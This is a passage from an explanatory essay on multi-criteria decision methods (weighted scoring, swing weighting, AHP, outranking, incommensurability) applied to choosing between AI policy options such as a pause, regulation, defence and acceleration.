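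Choosing the weights at random wouldn't favour any option either. If every set of weights is equally likely, each option wins a quarter of the time. This is because swapping catastrophe with public control, and early benefits with the spread of power, turns the pause's scores into regulate's. Every set of weights that favours the pause therefore has a matching set that favours regulate. Similar swaps turn the pause's scores into those of defend and accelerate.

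Real options are unlikely to be so evenly balanced. If one of them scored highest under 90% of randomly chosen sets of weights, that would be useful to know. But this method assumes that every set of weights is equally likely, which is a strange description of what people care about.

### When adding is legitimate

The formula works only if the criteria are preference-independent, meaning that people can judge a result on one criterion without knowing the results on the others. The Department for Communities and Local Government gives the example of a trifle. Adding up the amounts of jelly, custard and sponge won't predict how much someone enjoys it, because enjoyment depends on the proportions.

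The criteria "spread of power" and "public control" may fail this test. Someone might care a lot about having many AI developers if the public has no say over them, but very little if elected bodies can stop any major use of AI. In the four-option example, regulate scores 10 out of 10 for public control and 0 for the spread of power. At equal weights, that zero puts regulate 25 points behind defend, even though this person thinks public control has already dealt with the weakness.

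The value of early benefits also depends on the chance of catastrophe, because a cure is no use to people who die before it arrives. If a catastrophe would come before the benefits, a year's head start keeps 98% of its value at a 2% risk and 88% at a 12% risk. Those figures are close enough that adding the scores is a fair approximation. At the 75% risk in the AI Futures Project's example, the head start would keep only 25% of its value, and adding the scores would badly overstate the benefits.

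When two criteria are dependent, analysts can merge them into one. They can also reject every option that falls below a minimum standard, after which the remaining differences may be independent. A third remedy is to multiply scores instead of adding them, so that a very low score on one criterion greatly lowers the total. In the four-option example, every total would then be 0, because each option is the worst of the four on some criterion and scores 0 there. Multiplying would first require a scale on which 0 meant worthless.

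Criteria can be preference-independent even if one affects the other. In the manual's example, cars with nicer interiors usually cost more, but buyers can still judge the interior without knowing the price. Newer UK guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), is stricter and says that performance on one criterion should not directly influence performance on another. Taken literally, this would rule out using both catastrophe and delay as criteria, because delay gives researchers time to make AI safer. The manual's test is better for AI policy because people can dislike both danger and delay without knowing how they are connected.

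### Swing weighting

A criterion's weight should depend on both its importance and how much the options differ on it. Based on importance alone, preventing a catastrophe might get nearly all the weight. But as the 2024 guidance points out, even safety should get a low weight when a family compares cars that are all about equally safe.

Swing weighting takes the range into account by asking how much a move from the worst result to the best one is worth. Suppose a cautious legislator applies it to the four-option example:

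1. She imagines an option with the worst result on every criterion: a 12% chance of catastrophe, a ten-year delay, no computing power outside the three largest developers and a public control rating of 0.
2. She chooses the one criterion she would most like to move from worst to best. She picks catastrophe, and the swing from 12% to 2% gets 100 points.
3. She compares each of the other swings with that one. Ending the ten-year delay is worth 60% as much to her, so it gets 60. Raising public control from 0 to 10 gets 50, and raising the outside share of computing power from 0% to 50% gets 40.
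4. She divides each number by the total of 250 to get the weights.
5. She converts the weights back into exchange rates and asks herself whether she accepts them.

Her weight for catastrophe is 40% over a range of 10 percentage points, or 4% per point. Her weight for delay is 24% over 10 years, or 2.4% per year. She is therefore willing to wait 20 months to lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. If that seems wrong to her, she should change the swings.

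An impatient colleague gives 100 points to early benefits, 60 to catastrophe, 50 to the spread of power and 40 to public control. He would wait only about seven months for the same reduction in risk.

| | Cautious legislator | Impatient legislator |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of catastrophe | 24% + 16% = 40% | 24% |
| Weight of early benefits | 24% | 40% |
| Weight of spread of power | 16% | 20% |
| Weight of public control | 20% | 16% |
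| Total for pause | 56.8 | 39.6 |
| Total for regulate | 51.2 | 42.4 |
| Total for defend | 42.4 | 51.2 |
| Total for accelerate | 39.6 | 56.8 |

The cautious legislator can also use the sum in the first row to check her weights. Her weight for catastrophe equals her weights for early benefits and the spread of power combined, so she should value the swing on catastrophe as much as the other two swings together. Her weights are wrong if she clearly prefers one side of that comparison.

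The Department for Communities and Local Government describes a version for groups. Members write down their weights without discussion and then reveal them, for example by a show of hands. The members who gave the highest and lowest weights explain their reasons, and after a discussion the decision-maker or a few senior members settle the weight. Averaging the members' weights would be quicker, but it can produce a compromise that none of them supports.

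People who can't put numbers on the swings may still be able to rank them. A formula in the manual then turns the ranking into typical weights, which for four criteria are about 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%. In simulations by Edwards and Barron, this shortcut found the best option 75–85% of the time, and its mistakes lowered the score by only 2% on average.

The shortcut is cruder in the four-option example, where a 52% weight on the top-ranked criterion is enough to decide the winner. Suppose someone's real weights are 40% for catastrophe, slightly less for public control and 20% for early benefits. Regulate would score about 70 and the pause about 64. But if she reports only her ranking, the shortcut gives catastrophe 52% and the pause wins.

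### Saaty's analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty published in 1980, also adds up weighted scores, but it gets the weights and scores from comparisons in pairs. The decision-maker compares two criteria at a time and rates how much more important one is, on a scale where 1 means equally important, 3 moderately more, 5 strongly more, 7 very strongly more and 9 overwhelmingly more. She then compares the options in pairs on each criterion. With four criteria and four options, that takes 6 comparisons for the weights and 24 for the scores.

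Suppose she calls avoiding catastrophe strongly more important than early benefits (5) and overwhelmingly more important than the spread of power (9), and early benefits moderately more important than the spread of power (3). Each comparison also counts in reverse, so early benefits get 1/5 against catastrophe. One way to find the weights is to multiply each criterion's three numbers, including a 1 for the comparison with itself, and take the cube root:

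| Criterion | Calculation | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | ∛(1 × 5 × 9) | 3.56 | 75% |
| Early benefits | ∛(1/5 × 1 × 3) | 0.84 | 18% |
| Spread of power | ∛(1/9 × 1/3 × 1) | 0.33 | 7% |

Saaty's own calculation uses matrix algebra and gives almost the same weights. People generally find the questions easy, and the extra comparisons help reveal inconsistent answers. But some inconsistencies come from the scale, which stops at 9. If catastrophe is 5 times as important as early benefits, and early benefits are 3 times as important as the spread of power, catastrophe should be 15 times as important as the spread of power.

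A more serious problem is that she can answer all these questions without seeing the options. She would presumably call catastrophe "strongly more important" than early benefits whether its risk ranged from 2% to 12% across the options or only from 2% to 3%. Swing weighting would give catastrophe a far lower weight for the narrower range, while AHP could leave it at 75%.

### How an irrelevant option can change the result

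Swing weights are also easy to misuse, because they apply only to the ranges people had in mind when they set them. Suppose someone adds a fifth option to the four-option example, a reckless race with a 22% chance of catastrophe, no delay, no computing power outside the three largest developers and a public control rating of 0. Accelerate dominates the reckless race, so nobody should choose the race.

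The race still changes the scores. The worst chance of catastrophe is now 22% instead of 12%, so regulate's score on that criterion rises from 60 to 80, defend's from 30 to 65 and accelerate's from 0 to 50. Scores on the other criteria stay the same.

| Option | Total before the race | Total after, equal weights | Total after, catastrophe's weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 47.5 | 47.5 | 58 |
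| Regulate | 47.5 | 52.5 | 58 |
| Defend | 47.5 | 56.25 | 58 |
| Accelerate | 47.5 | 60 | 58 |
| Reckless race | – | 25 | 20 |

If the weights stay the same, adding a plan that nobody wants breaks the tie, putting accelerate first and the pause last. This happens because the new plan doubles the range for catastrophe from 10 to 20 percentage points, so the same weight now treats each point as equal to half a year of delay instead of a whole year. Doubling catastrophe's weight relative to the others, to 40% against 20% each, restores the original trade-off and the tie.

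The manual's simpler fix is to leave the scale unchanged and let new options score below 0 or above 100. The race then scores −100 on catastrophe and totals 0 at equal weights, while the other four stay at 47.5.

In AHP, adding an option can change the ranking even if it leaves every range unchanged. Belton and Gear (1983) first reported this effect, called rank reversal, in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*. According to *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004), it can happen even when the new option is an exact copy of an existing one.

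The trouble comes from the way AHP scales its scores, which makes the options share a fixed total on each criterion. The four-option example can show the effect of that step, although real AHP scores would come from pairwise comparisons and contain no zeros. Take weights of 24% for catastrophe, 26% for early benefits and 25% for each of the others, then add a second plan identical to accelerate:

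| Option | Share of the total before the copy | Share after the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 24.5% | 22.4% |
| Regulate | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| Defend | 25.2% | 19.2% |
| Accelerate | 25.5% | 18.4% |
| Copy of accelerate | – | 18.4% |

The order has reversed completely. The copy takes a large share of the points for early benefits, where accelerate does best. It takes none of the points for catastrophe, so the pause keeps its full share there. On the 0–100 scale, the copy would change nothing and accelerate would remain first.

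Defenders of AHP reply that a new option should sometimes change the ranking, because a thing can lose value when it stops being scarce. Scarcity may affect the value of a painting, but a subsidy for AI doesn't become a worse policy when a second official submits the same proposal. Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella call rank reversal AHP's best-known drawback, since it violates the principle that irrelevant alternatives shouldn't affect a choice. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* argues that rank reversal doesn't invalidate AHP, but that users have to identify the situations AHP suits. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* proposes linking the scaling of scores to the weights, much as doubling catastrophe's weight did for the reckless race.

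Other methods can also disagree on the same data. The manual ranks ten unnamed options by outranking, which compares them in pairs and penalises very poor results on a single criterion. Applying the additive formula to the same figures and weights leaves the first six places unchanged but moves the last option up to eighth. The winner is the same either way, but in a close contest like the four-option example, the method could decide the result.

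### Scoring packages of measures

Governments often adopt several measures at once, and the best package may not be the measures with the highest individual totals. The US Department of Energy faced this problem in the 1980s, when a multi-criteria analysis ranked five possible sites for nuclear waste. The department chose the first, third and fifth for further investigation. Keeney then looked for the best combination, reasoning that studying two very similar sites would waste money. His analysis still excluded the fifth site. Congress investigated the department's choice, and opponents filed 46 lawsuits.

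Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, score whole packages of AI policies. (Julia Barnett of Northwestern University led this work; she is not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher.) They study three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested the measures, such as making news publishers disclose their use of AI. A package gets the score

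F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the reduction in harm, C is the cost, D is public preference, and α, β and γ are the weights.

To estimate M, the team started with short stories about a harm, set in the United States about five years ahead. A language model rewrote each story as if the package were in force. Another model, o3-mini, rated both versions for how severe the harm was and how many people it affected, and M is the improvement in the ratings. For C, the four researchers rated the cost of each measure themselves. D comes from a survey in which people said how much they agreed with each measure and how high a priority it was.

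The 31 measures against political manipulation alone allow more than two billion packages. The team searched them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines high-scoring packages and makes random changes. It can miss the best package, so the researchers ran it several times for each set of weights. These are averages over the three harms:

| Weights (harm, cost, preference) | Measures selected | Share of those available | Fall in severity (5-point scale) |
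|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 6% | 1.28 |
| Only harm | 11 | 44% | 1.76 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 5 | 19% | 1.58 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 3 | 13% | 1.67 |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 7 | 26% | 1.73 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 2 | 7% | 1.19 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 2 | 7% | 1.42 |

The weights clearly matter, since counting only harm selects about 11 measures and equal weights usually select one. However, the extra ten measures lower severity by only another 0.48 points. The first measure may account for most of the reduction, or a language model may tend to write a happier story whenever the story includes a policy. The improvements did not differ significantly when Claude models did the rating, but this doesn't test whether the model that wrote the stories has that tendency.

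The packages are also small because the formula adds up the costs of all the measures but averages their preference scores. Each extra measure raises the package's cost, and even a popular measure lowers the package's preference score if it is less popular than the others. Barnett and colleagues chose the average to avoid rewarding packages for including everything. That is reasonable, but it means that the result "equal weights select 6%" is partly due to the formula.

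Equal weights also imply hidden exchange rates here. The team rescaled each component by how much it varied across 1,000 random packages, so equal weights treat a typical variation in cost as equal to a typical variation in harm. Adding very expensive measures to the list would increase the variation in cost and make each unit of cost count for less, just as the reckless race made each unit of catastrophe count for less.

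The harm scores are the weakest part. They measure perceived harm reduction, not the observed effects of any policy. The people whose ratings the team used to develop the AI rater also disagreed widely. Six or seven of them rated each of 234 stories, and their average agreement was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate test on 18 stories with many more raters, the AI rater's severity scores correlated at 0.79 with the human ratings. The AI rater may therefore predict the average opinion well even though few individuals share it.

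When cost had no weight, 67% of the runs selected at least one measure that an expert had judged legally or technically impossible, such as labelling every AI-generated post on social media. This result is useful even if the harm scores are poor. The researchers recommend removing such measures before the scoring starts. Otherwise, an unworkable measure could be selected because it scores well on other criteria.

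### Checking the weights

Without ranges, nobody can tell which exchange rates a set of weights implies. The 2024 guidance says that simple scoring and weighting, without swings, does not comply with the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to appraising policies. The guidance allows multi-criteria analysis only for narrowing down a long list of options, and requires cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the shortlist. Applying this to the four options would again raise the problem of pricing public control.

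Double counting can change the weights without anyone noticing. Suppose an analyst adds a fifth column, called "safety", to the four-option example, with the same scores as the catastrophe column, and gives all five columns equal weight. Catastrophe now has 40% of the weight. Pause scores 58, regulate 50, defend 44 and accelerate 38.

The Department for Communities and Local Government has a good test for less obvious cases of whether to count two criteria separately. A drug company might judge new compounds by both medical need and commercial value, which often go together. The company should imagine two compounds that differ only in medical need. If it still prefers the one that meets the greater need, medical need matters to it apart from commercial value. An actor can use the same test to decide whether to count the spread of power separately from public control.

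The last check, a sensitivity test, shows how far the weights can move before another option wins. For the cautious legislator, the pause leads as long as catastrophe has more than about 30% of the weight and the other criteria keep their proportions. Regulation leads between about 26% and 30%, and acceleration leads just below 26%. If she isn't sure whether her weight for catastrophe should be 40% or 25%, she can't yet tell from the scores which option to choose.

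The manual says that results are often surprisingly insensitive to the weights, because options that do well on one criterion tend to do well on others too. That may be true in the manual's main example, in which a family compares seven toasters, but it is less likely for AI policies that trade off speed against caution. Weights also can't make up for a missing criterion. The family hadn't included length as a criterion, and the winning toaster turned out to be too long for their small kitchen, so they bought the runner-up.

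Sensitivity tests should cover the scores as well as the weights. In the 2024 guidance's illustration, option A beats option C 85 to 78.5, and a modest change in the weights puts C ahead 83 to 82.5. But C's score on the first criterion is 40 in one table and 80 in the next, with no explanation. If the correct score is 40, A leads by 16.5 points under the original weights and by 7.5 under the changed ones.

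## Outcomes that cannot be put on one scale

The cautious legislator could say how much each criterion mattered to her. Someone else might understand the same questions and still be unable to say how much political freedom they would give up to lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. They may need more information or more time to think, but some philosophers believe it is also possible that no correct answer exists.

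### Ignorance, ties and incomparability

Outcomes that share no scale are incommensurable, but the options that produce them may still be comparable. Options are incomparable only when neither is better and they are not equally good. Even if safety and freedom share no scale, a rule that prevents a likely catastrophe and only requires researchers to fill out one extra form is clearly better than no rule.

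Philosophers use "incommensurable" in different ways. *Value Incommensurability* (Andersson and Herlitz, 2022) applies it to any options that cannot be ranked in the usual way. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), Chang complains that the word has covered "a jumble of loosely related ideas".

A choice can also be hard because people don't know enough. If legislators can't choose between licences and a pause because they don't know whether a rival country would obey, a better forecast may let them decide. But Wang argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) that some choices would stay hard even with perfect forecasts. The standard example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home with his mother. He could have known exactly how much good he would do in each place and still have found neither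 choice better.

A tie is a different case because the two options are equally good. Tossing a coin is then a sensible way to choose, and any small bonus makes one option better. If two audit firms would do equally good work for the same fee, a $10 discount from one is reason enough to hire it.

### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers use that sensitivity to small bonuses to test whether two options are equally good. The political philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, but it doesn't seem to. So the two careers are not equally good.

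Here is the same test applied to catastrophe and political freedom, with figures invented for this purpose and separate from the four-option example. Under a strict plan, a government agency reads all private messages about AI research and can ban publications for 20 years, and the chance of catastrophe over that time is 2%. Under an open plan, nobody reads the messages or bans anything, and the chance is 6%. A citizen who trusts both figures reasons as follows:

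1. Neither plan is better than the other.
2. The strict plan would be slightly better if the agency's powers ended a week sooner.
3. Even with that improvement, the strict plan would not be better than the open plan.
4. The original plans were therefore not equally good, because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps, so a critic has to reject one of them. Critics usually question the citizen's confidence in her own judgement. One plan may be better even though she can't tell which, and a week is too small a change to help her tell. The philosopher Donald Regan holds that once two things are described fully enough, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value.

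The argument is also more convincing when the improvement really is small and doesn't just sound small. Suppose it lowered the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1.9% instead. With about eight billion people alive, that would prevent roughly eight million expected deaths. If this doesn't sway the citizen either, she may be bad at imagining large numbers.

### Three explanations

Raz's explanation is that no relation of value holds between such options. He thinks that refusing to compare can be part of what makes some things valuable. For example, most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that someone willing to put a price on companionship isn't capable of having it. He doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more than money, since many people reasonably take jobs that keep them away from home.

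Political freedom may work similarly. A citizen who would sell her right to criticise the government for a high enough price arguably treats it as a possession rather than as part of being a citizen. Chang objects that this view makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. The objection has some force here, because governments that disagree about free speech would then disagree about whether the two plans can be compared.

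Chang argues that such options are comparable through a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". For example, Mozart was neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal, but it still makes sense to compare them. She therefore reserves "incomparable" for options that have no positive relation of any kind.

Chang's argument starts with a strict plan that lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 6% to 5.9%, which would clearly be worse than the open plan. Each later version of the strict plan lowers the chance by another tenth of a percentage point, until it reaches 2%. Chang thinks that one small change in a single respect can't make two comparable options incomparable. If she is right, the 2% version is still comparable with the open plan, and since neither is better and they aren't equal, they must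 be on a par.

*Parity and Comparability* objects that this principle nearly assumes the conclusion, because it leaves very little room for incomparability from the start. A more familiar worry about arguments of this kind is that small changes can add up to a real difference even when no single change seems to make one, as when a man goes bald by losing one hair at a time.

In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, the moral philosopher John Broome explains hard choices by the vagueness of "better", which has borderline cases just as "bald" and "red" do. Suppose a reasonable person could value the freedoms in the open plan at anything from 3 to 5 percentage points of catastrophe risk. The strict plan lowers the risk by 4 points. It is better if the freedoms are worth less than that and worse if they are worth more, so it is neither definitely better nor definitely worse. A plan that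 lowered the risk by 5.5 points would definitely be better, and one that lowered it by only 2 would definitely be worse. Ending the agency's powers a week sooner is too small an improvement to decide the matter.

Chang replies that people can settle borderline cases of ordinary vagueness by decree. If a club for bald men admits anyone with fewer than 1,000 hairs, that settles who counts as bald for its purposes. But if a finance ministry announced that political freedom was worth 3.8 points of catastrophe, citizens could still ask which plan was really better. Defenders of the vagueness view have attributed this doubt to high stakes, or to knowing that others would have chosen a different figure. Chang answers that the doubt arises even when a teacher compares two very different finger paintings.

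Her reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the citizen's problem is only about words. But vagueness explains something that is hard to explain on the other two views. Suppose a government rejects the strict plan and chooses the open one. A year later, with nothing else changed, it accepts a worse version of the strict plan, with a 2.5% chance of catastrophe. It now has strict rules and a 2.5% risk, when it could have had the same rules and a 2% risk.

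If the plans were incomparable or on a par, each decision was permissible on its own, and it is hard to say where the government went wrong. On Broome's view, at least one of the decisions was a mistake. The government should have accepted the first offer if the freedoms are worth less than 4 points, and refused the second if they are worth more than 3.5. At least one of these conditions holds whatever the freedoms are worth, though nobody can say which decision was the mistake.

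Chang's remedy is for a person choosing between options on a par to commit to one of them, which gives her a new reason to stick to it later. Broome points out that people often drift into a decision without committing to anything. Governments face a further difficulty because voters may replace the politicians who made the commitment.

### Does every choice reveal an exchange rate?

The strongest objection comes from economics, and it is that every choice implies an exchange rate between outcomes, even if the chooser says they can't be compared. If the citizen votes for the open plan, she must value her freedoms at least as much as a four-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe. An economist who watched enough of her choices could estimate her exchange rate closely.

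This reasoning assumes what it is supposed to prove. As Wang explains, the theory that choices reveal preferences assumes that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. This rules out incomparability from the start, so interpreting choices with the theory could never reveal any.

People can also choose an option without judging it better. In the fable of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands between two piles of hay, finds no reason to prefer either, and starves. Broome comments that the donkey died because it failed to be rational. A rational person could pick a pile without believing it was the better one. Similarly, the citizen might vote for the open plan because she has to choose before the ballot closes at eight, and she might have voted for the strict plan without feeling that she had made a mistake. Her vote shows which plan she chose, but it is weaker evidence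 of what the freedoms are worth to her.

The economist still has a good point about a series of decisions. Suppose a government passes a law that restricts researchers' speech and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It then rejects an equally restrictive law that would lower the chance by 1 percentage point. If it had passed the second law instead of the first, people would have been just as free and the risk would have been 0.9 percentage points lower. Nobody who cares about either freedom or safety has a reason to prefer what the government did.

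To avoid this kind of waste, a government needs to decide as if it had a fixed exchange rate, but it doesn't have to believe that the rate is the true one. So a person who denies that freedom and safety share a scale can still use an exchange rate as a working rule, and two governments that use different rates may both be reasonable.

A single choice between incomparable options can be reasonable too. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that a choice is rational if no available option is better than the one chosen. This condition is weaker than the usual requirement that the chosen option be at least as good as every other. *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?* (Hsieh, 2007) also argues that choices between incomparable options can be justified.

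Sen's rule may leave many options. Without any trade-offs, it removes only options that another option dominates, and one option can be obviously better than another without dominating it. Wang contrasts preventing the Holocaust with having a piece of cake. Preventing the Holocaust is obviously better, but it does not dominate, because the other option is better in one respect, having cake. Several methods try to narrow the list further without a common scale.

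### Minimum standards

The simplest method sets a minimum standard for each criterion and rejects every option that fails one. In the four-option example, a government might refuse any plan with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, which rules out "accelerate". If it also requires a public control rating of at least 5, "defend" fails too. Requiring at least 10% of frontier computing power to be outside the three largest developers rules out "regulate" and leaves only the pause. If the government also requires benefits to arrive within eight years, the pause fails and no option meets all four standards.

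The method suits cases where there is a clear threshold for "good enough". For example, a bridge has to carry the heaviest lorry on the road, and strength beyond that adds little. Some philosophers defend settling for good enough more generally, and consider it a virtue not to want the most of everything.

The method works less well when every further improvement matters. A 2% and a 9.9% chance of catastrophe both pass the 10% standard, so the method treats them alike. A plan with a 10.1% chance fails, even if it would bring cures ten years sooner than the plan that passed. The trade-offs also return when someone has to set the standards. After finding that no option passes all four, the government must make the choice it hoped to avoid, between accepting more delay and accepting more concentrated power.

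### Strict priority

Under strict priority, the decision-maker ranks options by one goal alone and uses the next goal only to break ties. The philosopher James Griffin called the underlying idea "trumping", which means that any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of another.

People sometimes seem to reason this way. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes experiments by the psychologists Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas, in which people chose between money, ordinary goods, and things that lose value when traded, such as friendship. They tended to choose things like friendship over money, and they found those choices the easiest. Beattie and Barlas concluded that people were following a rule instead of calculating a trade-off. People may choose differently when the offer is real, but the finding suggests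 that OpenAI's refusal to trade human control for superintelligence reflects a common way of thinking.

If avoiding catastrophe has strict priority, the four options rank in the order pause, regulate, defend, accelerate. But strict priority causes trouble when options differ very little on the first goal. Suppose a second pause would last 100 years, put all computing power in the hands of three companies and end public control, but had a 1.999% chance of catastrophe instead of the first pause's 2%. Strict priority would rank it first, because any gain in the first goal, however small, overrides any loss in the others. Two estimates of risk are almost never exactly equal, so the other goals would almost never affect the ranking.

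Giving freedom strict priority is just as extreme. The citizen would then have to choose the open plan even if it carried a 90% chance of catastrophe, as long as the strict plan limited freedom slightly more.

One might try to repair the rule by ignoring small differences. Suppose any two risks within one percentage point of each other count as a tie, and the earlier benefits then win:

| Plan | Chance of catastrophe | Delay of benefits |
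|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 10 years |
| B | 2.9% | 9 years |
| C | 3.8% | 8 years |

B beats A, because their risks count as tied and B is a year faster. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because A's risk is 1.8 points lower. So whichever plan the government adopts, another one beats it.

A better fix is to limit the priority. Griffin also described a weaker relation, in which one value outranks another only once there is enough of the other. For example, a government could put avoiding catastrophe first until the risk falls below 1%, and then let the other goals count. But someone has to choose the 1%, and that choice depends on how much the other goals matter.

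### Outranking

Outranking methods compare options in pairs and ask whether the case for one is strong enough, without adding up scores. The French mathematician Bernard Roy introduced the best-known family, ELECTRE, in the 1960s. Its simplest version decides whether option A outranks option B in two steps:

1. Add up the weights of all the criteria on which A is at least as good as B. This sum, the concordance, has to reach a set threshold, such as 60%.
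2. Check whether B is better than A by more than a set amount on any single criterion. If it is, that criterion vetoes the result and A does not outrank B.

The weights work like votes here and imply no exchange rates. Each weight is the amount of support its criterion gives to whichever option does better on it, and the size of the difference matters only for the veto. The method treats A and B as equally good if each outranks the other, and as incomparable if neither does, a result the additive model cannot represent.

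The cautious legislator's weights show how this works. She gave catastrophe 40%, early benefits 24%, the spread of power 16% and public control 20%. Each row of the table gives the concordance for one option over its rivals:

| | Over pause | Over regulate | Over defend | Over accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | – | 56% | 60% | 60% |
| Regulate | 44% | – | 60% | 60% |
| Defend | 40% | 40% | – | 56% |
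| Accelerate | 40% | 40% | 44% | – |

With a threshold of 60% and no vetoes, "pause" and "regulate" each outrank "defend" and "accelerate", but neither outranks the other. This narrows the four options to two. Under the additive model, "pause" won with 56.8 points to 51.2 for "regulate".

Suppose she adds a veto, so that no option can outrank another that brings the benefits eight or more years sooner. The pause no longer outranks accelerate, which brings them ten years sooner, but regulate still outranks it. If she lowers the veto to seven years, regulate no longer outranks accelerate either, and accelerate returns to the list. Raising the concordance threshold from 60% to 61% would return every option to the list. The method uses thresholds instead of exchange rates, and people may find thresholds just as hard to justify.

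Outranking can also produce cycles. If three plans rank A, B, C on one criterion, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third, and the criteria have equal weight, then A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, each with 67% support, so no plan ranks first overall. Majority voting has the same problem.

PROMETHEE, which the Belgian researcher Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, also compares options in pairs but can consider the size of the differences. For each criterion, the user chooses a function that turns a difference in results into a strength of preference between 0 and 1. The method then calculates how strongly each option beats its rivals on average, and how strongly they beat it. One version reports both figures and may leave some options incomparable. Another subtracts the second figure from the first, which always gives a complete ranking.

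### A five-week improvement

The four-option example with equal weights is the hardest case for outranking. Every option beats every other on exactly two of the four criteria, so every concordance is 50%, and the result depends on the threshold someone chose. With a 60% threshold, no option outranks any other, so all four are incomparable. With a 50% threshold, each would outrank all the others, so all four would tie as equally good.

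Dropping one criterion breaks the deadlock, but the winner depends on which one goes. If the other three keep equal weights, the option that outranks all its rivals is:

- accelerate, without catastrophe
- pause, without early benefits
- regulate, without spread of power
- defend, without public control

With all four criteria included and the scale unchanged, shortening the pause's delay by about five weeks, from 10 years to 9.9, raises its score on early benefits from 0 to 1. Its weighted total rises from 47.5 to 47.75, which puts it first. Outranking gives the same result as before, because the pause is still the slowest option and still beats each rival on two criteria. PROMETHEE can give the same result as either method. The four options remain tied if any difference counts as a full preference, but the pause wins if strength of preference grows in proportion to the difference.

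The weighted sum is right for someone who holds exactly the exchange rates that equal weights imply. The four options were equally good to her, so an improvement of five weeks is a reason to choose the pause, just as $10 was a reason to choose the cheaper auditor. Few people hold such exact exchange rates. If 0.13 percentage points of weight moved from catastrophe to early benefits, accelerate would rank above the improved pause. Someone who could not defend her weights to that precision has no reason to think that five weeks makes the pause the best option.

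She can check this by applying the small-improvement test to herself. If she would have been happy to choose among the four original options by coin toss but now firmly wants the pause, the weights describe her values well. If the five weeks leave her as undecided as before, the tie at 47.5 came from the scoring rather than from her values.

Outranking gives her the cautious answer, but for a poor reason. It would give the same answer if the pause delayed benefits by almost three years less, or 7.1 years. The pause would then lead the weighted sum by 7.25 points, and changing each weight by one percentage point could not reverse that. If the delay fell by another five weeks, to 7 years, the pause would match regulate on early benefits and outrank it with 75% support.

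The simplest version of ELECTRE does not even rank the new pause above the old one, despite the five-week improvement. The old pause is at least as good as the new one on three of the four criteria, so it has 75% support and outranks the new pause. The new pause also outranks the old one, so the method rates them as equally good, although the new one dominates. Analysts should therefore remove dominated options before they begin. Roy's later versions also soften the sharp thresholds.

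If someone has only rough weights, it makes more sense to calculate the totals under every set of weights she considers reasonable, and to reject an option only if another beats it under all of them. Suppose she considers any weight between 20% and 30% reasonable. With a delay of 9.9 years, no rival loses to the pause under all of these sets, so she keeps all four options. With a delay of 7.1 years, regulate loses to the pause under all of them, so she can drop it, but she still can't choose between the pause, defend and accelerate.

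### Fair procedures for the conflicts that remain

Karl de Fine Licht, a philosopher at Chalmers University of Technology, has built a procedure for public agencies around this combination of elimination and openly admitted indecision. *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* (de Fine Licht, 2025) divides conflicts by whether the values involved are derivative or fundamental. A derivative value matters because it serves something else. For example, an audit may matter because it is meant to catch dangerous models. Fundamental values include democracy, legality and other principles that a democratic state must uphold.

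He thinks analysis can narrow the choice when derivative values conflict. Officials first define their terms, since some conflicts disappear once people say exactly what they mean by "transparency". Then they eliminate options in three ways. They drop any option that another dominates. They drop any option that is worse under every reasonable definition of a vague term, which applies Broome's treatment of vagueness. Finally, they follow Sen's rule and drop any option that is definitely worse than at least one alternative. Engineers can also look for a redesign that reduces the conflict.

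When fundamental values conflict, de Fine Licht expects several options to survive all this. He rejects choosing between them at random, because people who have to live with an important decision deserve reasons for it. A fair procedure has to supply the justification instead, and he gives it six requirements:

- **Publicity:** Everyone can see the decision and the reasons for it.
- **Relevance:** People argue from evidence and from principles that others have reason to accept, and do not merely assert their own interests.
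- **Inclusion:** Everyone the decision affects can take part, and officials seek out groups that usually go unheard.
- **Fair cooperation:** Participants treat each other with respect, and those who know little about AI or formal debate get help.
- **Appeal and revision:** People can challenge the decision, and new evidence can change it.
- **Enforcement:** An oversight body makes sure that the officials keep to the other five.

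The participants deliberate first and settle what is left by a vote or something similar.

De Fine Licht applies the framework to a tool that the Swedish Public Employment Service uses to decide which jobseekers get help. A neural network estimates each person's chance of finding work, and caseworkers have to follow its recommendation in most cases. The network was right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for a simpler model that caseworkers could explain. Swedish law requires officials to justify their decisions, so the simpler model did better on legality and democracy but worse on accuracy, and neither model dominated the other.

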